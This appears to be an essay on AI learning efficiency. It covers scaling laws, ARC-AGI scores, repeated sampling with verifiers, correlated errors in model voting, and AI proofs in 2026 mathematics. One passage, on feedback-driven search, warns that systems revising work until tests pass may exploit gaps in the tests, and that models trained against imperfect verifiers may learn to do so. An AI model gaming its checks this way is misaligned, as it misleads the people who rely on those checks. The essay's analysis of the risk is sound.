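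The formula is also less reliable at the extremes. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further one goes beyond the computing budgets used to fit it, and an infinite model is infinitely far beyond them. In *Skaling* (2026), a formula in which size and data interact, instead of adding separately, mostly predicted larger runs better. A different formula could give a different saving, but the saving would probably still be limited as long as an infinitely large model with little data predicts text badly.

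Patel infers that people are on a different scaling curve, meaning that they learn by some method for which these constants don't hold. That seems likely, but the calculation can't establish it, because it compares models at equal loss and people never reach that loss. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) observes that even the small models of 2019 seem to beat people at guessing the next token, yet were far worse than people at nearly everything else. What a teenager learns from 200 million words therefore doesn't show up as a low loss. The calculation does rule out the possibility that bigger models trained by the present method would learn from as little data as people do.

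### What people bring with them

The main objection to these comparisons is that they are unfair. Teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours, but by then they have spent sixteen years watching things move and being driven around. A new network starts from random numbers and has to learn what an object is while it learns to steer.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this head start helps. They built a simple platform game with ladders, spikes, a key and a door, then hid the cues that people rely on. Some versions replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks, or used background textures to obscure which surfaces could bear weight. Others made things that worked alike look different, or turned the whole game on its side. People finished the ordinary game in under two minutes. When the researchers hid the main object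 cues all at once, people took more than 20 minutes, moved almost at random and often resorted to memorising what had worked. Hiding what objects meant barely affected a learning program that played a smaller version, because it had no prior knowledge that spikes were harmful.

So a tenfold difference in learning speed can come entirely from what a learner already knows. Critics who compare a practised human with an untrained network are partly measuring the effect of sixteen years of childhood. But the experiment doesn't show whether a machine with the same prior experience would learn as quickly. Nobody has yet given a general learning program the equivalent of eighteen years of video, games and books and then taught it to drive in 30 hours. If that were easy, someone surely would have done it, because it would be much cheaper than what the self-driving companies have done.

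Some people extend the reply to evolution and regard a billion years of natural selection as our pretraining. Patel answers that the genome is too small to contain a trained brain. He puts it at three gigabytes, of which one or two per cent codes for proteins, while frontier models take up terabytes. (At two bits for each of its three billion letters, the genome is under one gigabyte, which strengthens his case.) He thinks evolution at most found good settings and objectives for the learning process.

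I think he is right about storage, which is awkward for people who appeal to evolution. If evolution had given us a stock of knowledge, that knowledge would count as data, and human learning might be nothing special. If it gave us a compact and excellent way of learning instead, that explains the gap, but people would still be the better learners.

Sight and hearing are harder to measure. Patel thinks that a childhood of sensory experience comes to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would still be far less than a model's corpus. Counted in bits, however, the child receives more data than the model. The optic nerve of one eye has about a million fibres, each carrying roughly ten bits a second, so over the 200 million waking seconds before the age of twelve it delivers about 2 × 10^15 bits. Forty trillion tokens of text, at about four bits each, contain 1.6 × 10^14. *Catapulting*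 objects that such raw counts mean little because most of what we see is repetitive, as when someone sits in a room staring at a screen.

Patel's best evidence here is that people who are blind or deaf miss an enormous share of this input and are just as intelligent as everybody else, so the billions of sensory tokens can't be what makes people clever. This counts heavily against the idea that the sheer amount of sensory input explains human learning. It counts less against the idea that some rich contact with the world is necessary, because a blind child still hears and handles things. Patel adds that deaf people who use only sign language and reading take in far less than 200 million words. That is doubtful for deaf children in signing families, who are surrounded by language all day like any other child.

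Some of the gap also comes from developers' choices. For years they could get new text more cheaply than they could make models learn more from old text, so they had little reason to use less data. When data is scarce, networks can do much better than their reputation suggests. EfficientZero V2, a program that learns an internal model of a game and uses it to plan, beat the human baseline on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. It did badly on several games that require long exploration with few rewards, where a person would already know to look for a key.

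None of these replies fully answers Patel's complaint about later skills. We can treat a model's trillions of training tokens as a substitute for childhood and schooling, and compare the trained model with an educated adult. That adult doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. If models still need hundreds of experts for each new skill after that training, they are slower learners than educated adults.

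### Learning within a prompt

But a trained model can also learn from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. When given three words of an invented code with their translations, it will often translate a fourth. Each layer of the network combines the examples with the new word, so the intermediate values it computes, and therefore its predictions, come to reflect the rule. The same mechanism lets it use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading the manual once, or follow the conventions of a codebase it has just opened.

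This is the fairest comparison with an adult learning something new, and models do surprisingly well on it. *Catapulting* treats it as a puzzle that networks need so much pretraining data when they seem "roughly as good as humans" in narrow, like-for-like tests. Its examples include models that translated a language new to them after reading a grammar book. Such models have a kind of quick learning, even though they needed an enormous amount of text to acquire it.

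Examples in a prompt can teach a model only so much. If a few of them were enough to teach it to prepare a merger properly, AI companies could stop paying experts billions of dollars a year for demonstrations. What a model learns within a prompt also disappears when the conversation ends, unless something saves it. A new employee who learns on Monday that one client hates phone calls will remember in March. A model can use that fact later only if it identified the fact as worth saving and kept a note. Agents now keep such notes, and the notes have mattered a great deal in tests of learning.

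### New puzzles and new games

The best-known tests of learning from little data are the ARC-AGI series, which began with Chollet's puzzles. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to learn by trial and error what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win.

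At the launch of the third version, The Decoder reported, every frontier model scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Results*, the scoreboard of the foundation that runs the tests, shows what happened next:

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
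| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The games matter more than the puzzles for premise 3, because the score depends on how many actions the player takes as well as on whether it wins. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it, out of about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than this on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. The foundation had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines, but the gap lasted about six months.

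Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the test software also preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect with the previous model. Preserving the reasoning seems fairer to me, since human players don't forget their thoughts after every move.

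Systems built outside large companies with publicly described methods have this ability too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built around an openly available model, which ran on a single graphics card for the games. The system tries short sequences of moves and records confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files that it consults later. It scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 without any training on the test games, so it learned about them only through its prompt and notes. On the grid puzzles, the winning score in the foundation's annual contest rose from 24% (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026) to 91.25% a year later (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

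In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only about a thousand ARC puzzles. It solved 44% of the first version of ARC and 7% of the second. That is remarkable for a network trained without any text, but far below what large pretrained models achieve. The gap suggests that those models, like Dubey's human players, learn a new game quickly largely because of their extensive earlier learning.

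It is now hard to maintain that systems built on bulk data can't learn an unfamiliar task from little experience. One could still object that the task wasn't so unfamiliar, since the foundation published 25 of the games and developers could have built thousands of similar ones for practice. Inkling 2 Small solves four fifths of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but almost none of the games, which suggests that skill at one kind of novelty need not carry over to another. The foundation does not go as far as calling Astra generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Fewer actions also needn't mean less effort. Astra's best run cost about $19,000 in computing, while the human players received about $13 for each game they attempted. But a player who learns a strange game in half the usual number of moves is still learning that kind of task quickly, however long they think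 between moves.

### When inefficient training pays

Patel doesn't conclude that slow learning makes AI useless. A person who had to read all the world's public code before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training, since life is too short and one programmer can work on only one project at a time. A model can do the reading in months and then work on millions of projects at once. If teaching it a skill costs $50 million and the skill is used a billion times, the teaching costs five cents per use, so the developer can be a thousand times less efficient than a human teacher and still make money.

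The same calculation shows that training isn't worthwhile for rarely needed skills. If people need a skill only 10,000 times, each use must cover $5,000 of the training cost, and if they need it ten times, nobody will pay for the training. Work that changes faster than developers can retrain the model has the same problem, as does work that only a handful of people know how to do. A model can still do many of these tasks by learning within a prompt, when the missing knowledge fits into some documents. It isn't clear that this works for tasks that take people years of practice.

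Patel says that how much of the economy this covers is a question about jobs more than about AI. He thinks software engineers face problems far from the training data every day, and he would bet that demand for them will be higher in 2028 than now. The AI companies hope to get around the difficulty by first automating their own research, then having the automated researchers find a better way for AI to learn. Until that works, the safest job may be something like looking after an unusual old dam that takes years to get to know, behaves differently from other dams, and has never failed in a way that anyone could learn from.

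## Making many attempts and keeping the right one

If a program crashes on a test machine, the crash costs a few cents and the model can write another, whereas a dam's failure allows no second try. Repeated sampling takes advantage of work that can be retried by having a model attempt the same problem many times, then using a verifier or a vote to pick the answer to keep. These attempts also count as samples under premise 1, and they support the idea that quantity can replace intelligence more strongly than reading does, because a solver that is bad at a problem can still end up with the solution.

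Suppose a solver has the same chance p of being right on every try. It fails all of k independent tries with probability (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A solver with a 0.1% chance of being right on each try has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1,000) of being right at least once in 1,000 independent tries, and a 95% chance in 3,000. Independence is a fair assumption for one model working on one problem, because the model picks its tokens partly at random and separate runs don't share information. But the chance per try has to be large enough, and if it is zero, no number of tries will help.

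### A million programs for one problem

Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, used this method on about as large a scale as anyone had. AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs for each programming contest problem. To vary the programs, it wrote half in Python and half in C++, and put random topic labels and difficulty ratings in the prompt. Each problem came with a few sample inputs and outputs, and AlphaCode threw out the roughly 99% of programs that got these wrong.

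Thousands of programs could still remain, and AlphaCode could submit only ten. A second model generated more test inputs, and the system grouped together the programs that gave the same outputs. It then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group. This works because correct programs tend to behave alike, while wrong ones fail in many different ways.

AlphaCode solved 21.0% of the problems in a validation set with 1,000 samples per problem, 26.2% with 10,000, 31.8% with 100,000 and 34.2% with a million. Taking a thousand times as many samples therefore added 13 percentage points. In ten simulated contests, AlphaCode placed slightly below the middle of the field on average. A person who needed a million drafts to do that wouldn't seem gifted, and "useful but of a lower kind" seems a fair description of AlphaCode.

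In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested repeated sampling on five kinds of task with models that weren't built for it. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is right. On contest programming, the small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% coverage with one sample per problem to 7.1% with 10,000. The older Pythia models solved none of these problems even with 10,000 samples each, probably because they had trained on less code.

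Their best-known result comes from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in published software, where the software's own tests decide whether a repair works. An openly available DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts, while the best system of the time fixed 43% with one attempt. The method could also save money. Five attempts with the weaker DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the faults for about $11 in all, whereas single attempts with the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51.

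### What a faulty verifier lets through

These results depend on tests that can recognise a right answer. Take the solver that is right once in 1,000 tries, and give it a verifier that passes every right answer but also wrongly passes 1% of bad ones. In 1,000 tries the solver produces, on average, one right answer and 999 bad ones. The verifier passes the right answer and about ten of the bad ones, so only about 9% of the answers it passes are right. In general, if f is the share of bad answers that the verifier passes,

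share of passed answers that are right = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f)

This formula doesn't include the number of tries. More tries produce more passed answers, but still only 9% of them are right. To raise that to 90%, the verifier would have to pass no more than one bad answer in about 9,000. A solver that is right half the time would also be enough, since 99% of the answers the same verifier passes would then be right. A worse solver needs a stricter verifier, which seriously limits how far many attempts can make up for poor ones.

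Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often programs that pass a task's ordinary tests are still wrong. They used two sets of small programming tasks, drawing at least 200 samples per task from most models on one set and 50 on the other. They kept the programs that passed the ordinary tests and ran them on a much more thorough set of hidden tests. Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. For example, one task asked for the positive numbers in a list, and a program that turned fractions into whole numbers passed because the ordinary tests contained no fractions. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries.

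Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing was free. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. Extra tries do harm because the solver finishes the easy tasks early, so the programs that pass late are mostly for hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. For some models this shift toward hard tasks was slow, and many more tries were worthwhile.

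The models in this experiment are old and the tasks are small, but the ceiling follows from the formula and applies to any solver whose verifier makes mistakes. Better tests can raise the ceiling. Li and colleagues found that in earlier collections of contest problems, 30–60% of the programs that passed were wrong, and they cut this to 4% in their own collection, partly by generating more tests. Verifiers also reject correct answers. Brown and colleagues found that for 35 of 122 contest problems, the tests rejected programs that the collection listed as correct. This kind of mistake matters less because it usually only adds some extra tries.

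Language models can act as verifiers where no tests exist. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind research agent on 700 Paul Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. A verifier that read proofs in ordinary language passed 212 of the answers. Human mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of these, and 137 were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 correctly solved a misreading of the problem, often a trivial one. Only 13, or 6.5%, solved the problem Erdős had meant to ask, and most of those problems already had solutions in the literature. The verifier was still useful, because the mathematicians didn't have to check the other 488 answers.

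A proof checker such as Lean, which tests every step of a formal proof against fixed rules, would have caught the flawed proofs. Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as the exception to their argument, because a proof that passes is correct. f is then effectively zero, and every right answer among the attempts counts. But a checker compares the proof only with the formal statement it receives, so it wouldn't have caught the 50 misreadings. Feng and colleagues describe one case in which the agent correctly solved a problem as Erdős had written it, but Erdős had written it wrongly.

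Without a proof checker, a second verifier can help a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two independent verifiers each pass 1% of bad answers, only 0.01% get past both, and the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 9% to 91%. If both make the same mistakes, it stays at 9%. *Viva La Vida* (2026) reports on a group of AI agents that tried to solve an open problem and had other models review their proofs. In three of twelve reviews, a Gemini model approved a false proof, once calling it "mathematically rigorous, complete", and each time a GPT model rejected it. With Gemini as the only reviewer, the system would have announced three false solutions. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combines many unreliable verifiers and warns against simply averaging their scores, because the worst verifiers drag down the result.

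### Voting when there is no verifier

For many questions, an answer can't be checked by running a program or verifying a proof. The usual substitute is to collect many answers and keep the most common one. The case for this goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, which *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states in its modern form. If an odd number of voters choose independently between two options, and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right, then the chance that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty.

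Voting amplifies whatever tendency the voters have, including a tendency to be wrong. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win a vote by being more common than any single wrong one. A solver that is right 20% of the time can therefore win if its mistakes are scattered. But a solver that is right once in 1,000 tries will almost always lose, so voting can't rescue a rare success the way a verifier can. Brown and colleagues found this when they tested a small Llama model on competition mathematics problems. As the number of samples rose from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the accuracy of their best voting or scoring method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. For more than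 half of the problems, the model had produced the right answer but these methods failed to pick it.

Condorcet's voters also have to make their mistakes independently. Models that learned from much the same web pages may not. Let r be the correlation between the mistakes of any two voters, so that r is 0 when their mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they are always wrong on the same questions. The average of n votes then has a variance 1 + (n − 1) × r times as large as it would be if the votes were independent. In that respect the n voters are worth only

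n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches 1/r. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth 9.9 independent ones, and no number of voters is worth more than ten.

This cap applies to how steady the vote is, but accuracy also depends on whether there are questions that most voters get wrong, as *Odds Law* (2026) shows. Suppose each voter is right 70% of the time on four fifths of the questions, but only 20% of the time on the rest, which are misleading. The voters are right 60% of the time overall, the correlation between them is 0.17, and any number of them is worth at most six independent voters. A very large committee will get nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it can't do better than 80%. If the voters were right 55% of the time on the misleading questions, a large enough committee would get almost everything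 right.

Language models seem to face many questions like that. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would have given 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. This weakens the case for relying on better models to check one another.

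Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much correlated mistakes weaken a panel of models. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' mistakes was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. Adding more models like them could not have raised that above 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Results were similar for a second set of sentences and for a task of choosing the likelier of two explanations.

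*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same pattern for 15 models on 305 multiple-choice legal questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. (A few questions were unfair, since they referred to a document that the models couldn't see.)

| Panel | Majority vote | Best single model | Expected if mistakes were independent |
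|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, first set of sentences | 72.0% | 71.8% | about 94% |
| Kohli, second set of sentences | 77.7% | 84.2% | about 92% |
| Kohli, choice of explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | about 96% |
| Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% | not reported |

In three of the four cases, the best model alone would have done better than a vote. On 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models got the right answer. But it wasn't the same model every time, and voting gave no way to identify which one to trust.

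Human voters share mistakes too, though apparently fewer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three leading models' forecasts on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. By the 1/r rule, a crowd of such models is equivalent to at most 1.3 independent forecasters, and a crowd of people to at most three to ten. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three model calls on trading decisions had a correlation of 0.96. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, whereas a majority of independent votes would have been right 64.9% of the time.

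Even estimates that account for these correlations can overstate how well a panel will do. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, so no method of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair predicted that all would fail on only 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small number, but a higher rate of shared failure is what one would expect if there are some problems that no current method can solve.

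*LLMs as a Jury* (2026), by contrast, finds that agreement among independently trained models can identify right answers better than process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution. This is consistent with the other evidence, because the method works when the models' mistakes differ, and beating a scoring model is easier than beating the best member of the panel. Organisations can also require more than a simple majority. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used the votes of 28 models to choose thresholds for cases where a wrong approval is worse than a wrong refusal, or the reverse. Even very large committees still had some error because their members shared mistakes.

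All this weakens the comparison between a large group of AI systems and an organisation of mediocre people, because such an organisation gets much of its strength from members who notice different things. Ten thousand copies of one model can do ten thousand jobs, but if they vote on a single question, they will mostly give the same answer. This is more worrying when the same model is used in many roles.

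### Using failures to guide the next attempt

Simple resampling makes no use of failed attempts. In the experiments of Brown and colleagues, the thousandth attempt at a problem started from the same prompt as the first and used nothing from the 999 before it. A search can be much faster if failures guide the next attempt. Suppose a proof needs ten steps, and the model has a one-in-ten chance of getting each step right. A complete attempt succeeds about once in ten billion tries. If a program checks each step before the model moves on, the model needs about ten tries per step, or about 100 in all. Real proofs are less tidy, because a valid step can lead nowhere, but the example shows how useful it is to know where an attempt failed.

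Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus makes repeated attempts at a proof until one passes a check. A language model writes a proof in Lean, Lean checks it, and any error messages go into the prompt for the next attempt. The most elaborate version also keeps a shared pool of partial proofs, which other models rate for plausibility and novelty. According to *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), this version solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, including two that had been open for 56 years, for a few hundred dollars per problem. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that the simplest version, just a model and Lean's messages in a loop, later proved the same nine, though it cost more on the hardest ones.

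*Eureka* (2026) describes a public service that does something similar with an openly available model. It reports that the service proved 670 of 672 formal problems from the Putnam, a hard university mathematics competition. Across eight sets of problems, the first recorded run proved 83.4%, and restarting from saved work raised this to 94.2%. On 24 olympiad problems, the number solved rose from 5 to 22. Some of the improvement may come from more computing time, since the paper doesn't compare restarting from saved work with starting afresh for equally long. Before returning a proof, the service confirms that it still addresses the original statement and leaves no gaps. Checking takes 9% of the running time, compared with 86% for writing the attempts.

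The formula for independent tries no longer describes such systems, because p changes from one attempt to the next. A system that reads an error message, works out which step failed and repairs it is also doing more than making many attempts. People solve hard problems in much the same way, so if needing many attempts were a sign of lower intelligence, it would be one in most mathematicians too. One can still agree with Tao that the method is clever rather than intelligent, but the large number of attempts is no longer a good reason to do so.

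However, feedback makes a faulty verifier more dangerous. With blind resampling, a wrong answer passes by chance, but a system that revises its work until the tests pass may end up finding the gaps in them. Stroebl and colleagues also warn that models trained against imperfect verifiers may learn to exploit them.

### Which problems many attempts can reach

In The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*, Terence Tao says that the useful amount of automation is "roughly proportionate to how stringent your verification is", and that going beyond it produces slop. For example, a solver that is right once in 1,000 tries is valuable with a proof checker, poor with a verifier that passes 1% of bad answers, and useless if the answer is chosen by vote. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, he adds that anyone can now generate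 thousands of theories about a scientific problem, so the scarce resource is testing.

Strict checking isn't enough. AlphaProof Nexus left 344 of the 353 Erdős problems unsolved, even though Lean checked every attempt. The solver must also have a real chance of success, either on a whole attempt or on each step if the feedback is good enough, and failures must use few resources and do little harm. Formal mathematics meets all these conditions for a growing number of problems, and software with thorough tests comes close.

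Other work meets these conditions only in part. A model can propose 10,000 drug molecules in an afternoon, but each promising one needs a laboratory test, and the few that survive need years of trials in people. A contract is even harder to check, because a badly worded clause may do no harm until the parties have a dispute ten years later. A lawyer could ask for 500 drafts of that clause, but she would have to read them all, and she would need most of the knowledge required to write the clause in order to pick the best one.

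## The mathematical results of 2026 as a test

Mathematicians are better off than that lawyer because a program can check all 500 drafts. If many attempts by a second-rate intelligence can produce first-rate work in any field, they should do so in mathematics. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove, so that year's results are a fair test of premise 3.

At the start of 2026, many mathematicians, including Terence Tao, thought AI could supply breadth but still needed people for depth. On this view, a model can draw on every branch of mathematics and try the standard methods on hundreds of neglected problems, while a specialist can work on one problem for years until they find a new idea. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* quotes Tao on an early AI solution to an Erdős problem. He compared the system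 to a clever student who has memorised everything for the test but lacks "a deep understanding of the concept".

Tao had also given a reason to expect the most famous problems to remain unsolved. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, quotes a March interview in which Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they are fairly sure that a solution needs either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. Tao guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

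### More zeros on the line

The Riemann zeta function is a formula that encodes how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Its inputs are complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part and can be plotted as points on a plane. The inputs that make the function equal zero are called its zeros. Apart from some that mathematicians understand well, the zeros all lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros in the strip lie on its center line, called the critical line, where the real part is ½. Nobody could prove this, so mathematicians tried to prove that at least some share of these zeros lie on the line. By 2026 they had gradually raised the proven share to 41.6%.

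In August an unreleased version of Claude raised it to 67.2%. Anthropic says that Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked the model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and refereed one another's arguments. Sumner mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going". The model wrote 31 million tokens over the two sessions.

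The proof combines a 2000 paper by Bombieri with recent papers by Aryan and by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh. The recent papers showed how to use certain techniques from 1973 without assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Claude set up a space in which zeros on the line contribute positive directions and zeros off it contribute negative ones, then used an inequality to limit how the zeros could be divided between the two groups.

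A toy example shows how such an inequality can work. Suppose a list of positive and negative numbers adds up to 60, and their squares add up to 90. Then at least 60² ÷ 90 = 40 of them must be positive, even if the individual numbers are unknown. Anthropic says the decisive step was to treat the whole space at once, with its positive and negative parts together.

This fits the idea of AI as a source of breadth fairly well, since the ingredients were already in print. But nobody supplied depth during the run. Sumner couldn't have told Claude which of its ideas were promising, and Anthropic's mathematicians examined the argument only after it existed. The depth came from the earlier papers, which had not combined the ingredients.

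### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that they have solutions in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or could develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

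OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents a proof that singularities can form. A smooth force pushes a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid forms a vortex that narrows, stretches and speeds up without limit, although its energy stays finite.

Much of the method came from people. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the usual approach was to simulate a flow that seemed to blow up and then prove that computing errors couldn't account for it. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed an approach that needed no computer. He and his adviser, Diego Córdoba, combined infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a cascade that contained a singularity.

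By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had done this for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. But adding up the layers made the force rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the pair the heroes of the story.

OpenAI's staff began on 1 September. They asked some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. They also set some easier problems, and nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours showing that the Euler equations can blow up with no force. Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, had a coding agent collect the most useful insights from each group, and used these in new prompts.

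The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. It found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean, the proof checker.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem. For a person who talks at 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day, that comes to:

130 billion tokens × ¾ = 97.5 billion words

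97.5 billion words ÷ 150 = 650 million minutes

650 million minutes ÷ 60 ÷ 16 = about 677,000 days, or 1,850 years

To finish in 2026, a person would have had to start talking in the second century. On the same scale, Claude's work on the zeta function comes to about five months.

The comparison is unfair to the machine in some ways. People do much of their thinking without words, and a mathematician can work productively for an afternoon while saying almost nothing. The agents' tokens include program code and 2.7 million messages to one another. Also, no single person had brought the problem to where it stood in August. Twenty people working on it since Leray's paper would have spent a total of about 1,840 years. On the other hand, the figure leaves out the model's training data and the human research it drew on.

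Credit is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. OpenAI started its own effort after hearing rumours that turned out to be about Buckmaster and Alpöge.

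In a blog post, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) quotes Buckmaster as saying that he asked whether the model had trained on the pair's sessions in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, where they had put all their drafts, and got no answer. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, but that it couldn't rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that its system solved the Euler problem by a totally different method, though its Navier–Stokes proof followed one similar to the pair's.

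If the drafts reached the training data, the model had more human help than its prompts contained. But Buckmaster and Alpöge also relied heavily on AI, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who invented the method, had not got past the rough force without it. So AI did much of the work on that step whether or not the model had trained on the drafts.

### From 372 results to the Riemann hypothesis

In August, the mathematician Timothy Gowers thought that models weren't yet better than all people at all of mathematics. If they were, he reasoned in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026), their speed would let them produce far more results than they had so far. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, the kind of output he had found missing. This removed his reason for doubt, but it doesn't prove that the models are better than all people at all of mathematics.

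*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and his co-authors consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Almost all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

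Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens. A person would take between five days and three and a half months to speak that much. The failures should arguably count too, because the model tried about eleven problems for each one it made progress on. If each failure used as many tokens as a success, the total per success is still at most about three years of talking, roughly the length of a doctorate. So even if the sheer number of agents explains the September result, it doesn't explain these.

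One October result required more than the standard procedure. It proves that the zeta function has no zeros in the critical strip with a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. Until then, mathematicians had been able to exclude zeros only from a sliver that narrows farther up the strip. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

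Alpöge then released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. He had found it with Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as Lean's standard library states it. They also ran the proof through several checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one. (A mathematician working without AI, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has a draft proof of more than 900 pages, but by his own account it is far from ready.)

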